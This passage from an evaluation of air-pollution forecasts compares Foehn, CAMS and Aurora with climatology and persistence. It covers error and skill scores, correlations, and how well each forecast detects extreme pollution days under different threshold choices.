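The margins over seasonal climatology were smaller. At the European stations, Kheder and colleagues found an RMSE of 11.0 for climatology, 10.7 for CAMS and 9.8 for Foehn, which gives skill scores of only 0.03 for CAMS and 0.11 for Foehn. The climatology came from the pollution maps, which match European measurements poorly. A climatology calculated from each station's own past measurements would probably be harder to beat.

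Kheder and colleagues compared Foehn's week-ahead forecasts with the maps over all land. Foehn's error was 3% lower than that of seasonal climatology, and their correlations were 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. Both correlations exceed the benchmark goal of 0.70, but pooling places with very different average pollution inflates them.

Persistence did best at detecting extreme days when the threshold for an extreme was the maps' local 99th percentile. The detection score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones.

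| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 4 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (station measurement) | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Foehn | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Aurora | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| CAMS | 0.33 | 0.25 |

By this score, a four-day-old measurement detected extremes slightly better than Foehn did one day ahead. The thresholds may explain part of this. If a station regularly records higher values than the maps show, many of its ordinary days count as extreme, and the previous day's measurement will usually be above the threshold too. When the thresholds were taken from each station's own measurements, Foehn, CAMS and Aurora scored almost the same one day ahead (0.44 to 0.45), and Foehn scored lower than the other two from the second day.
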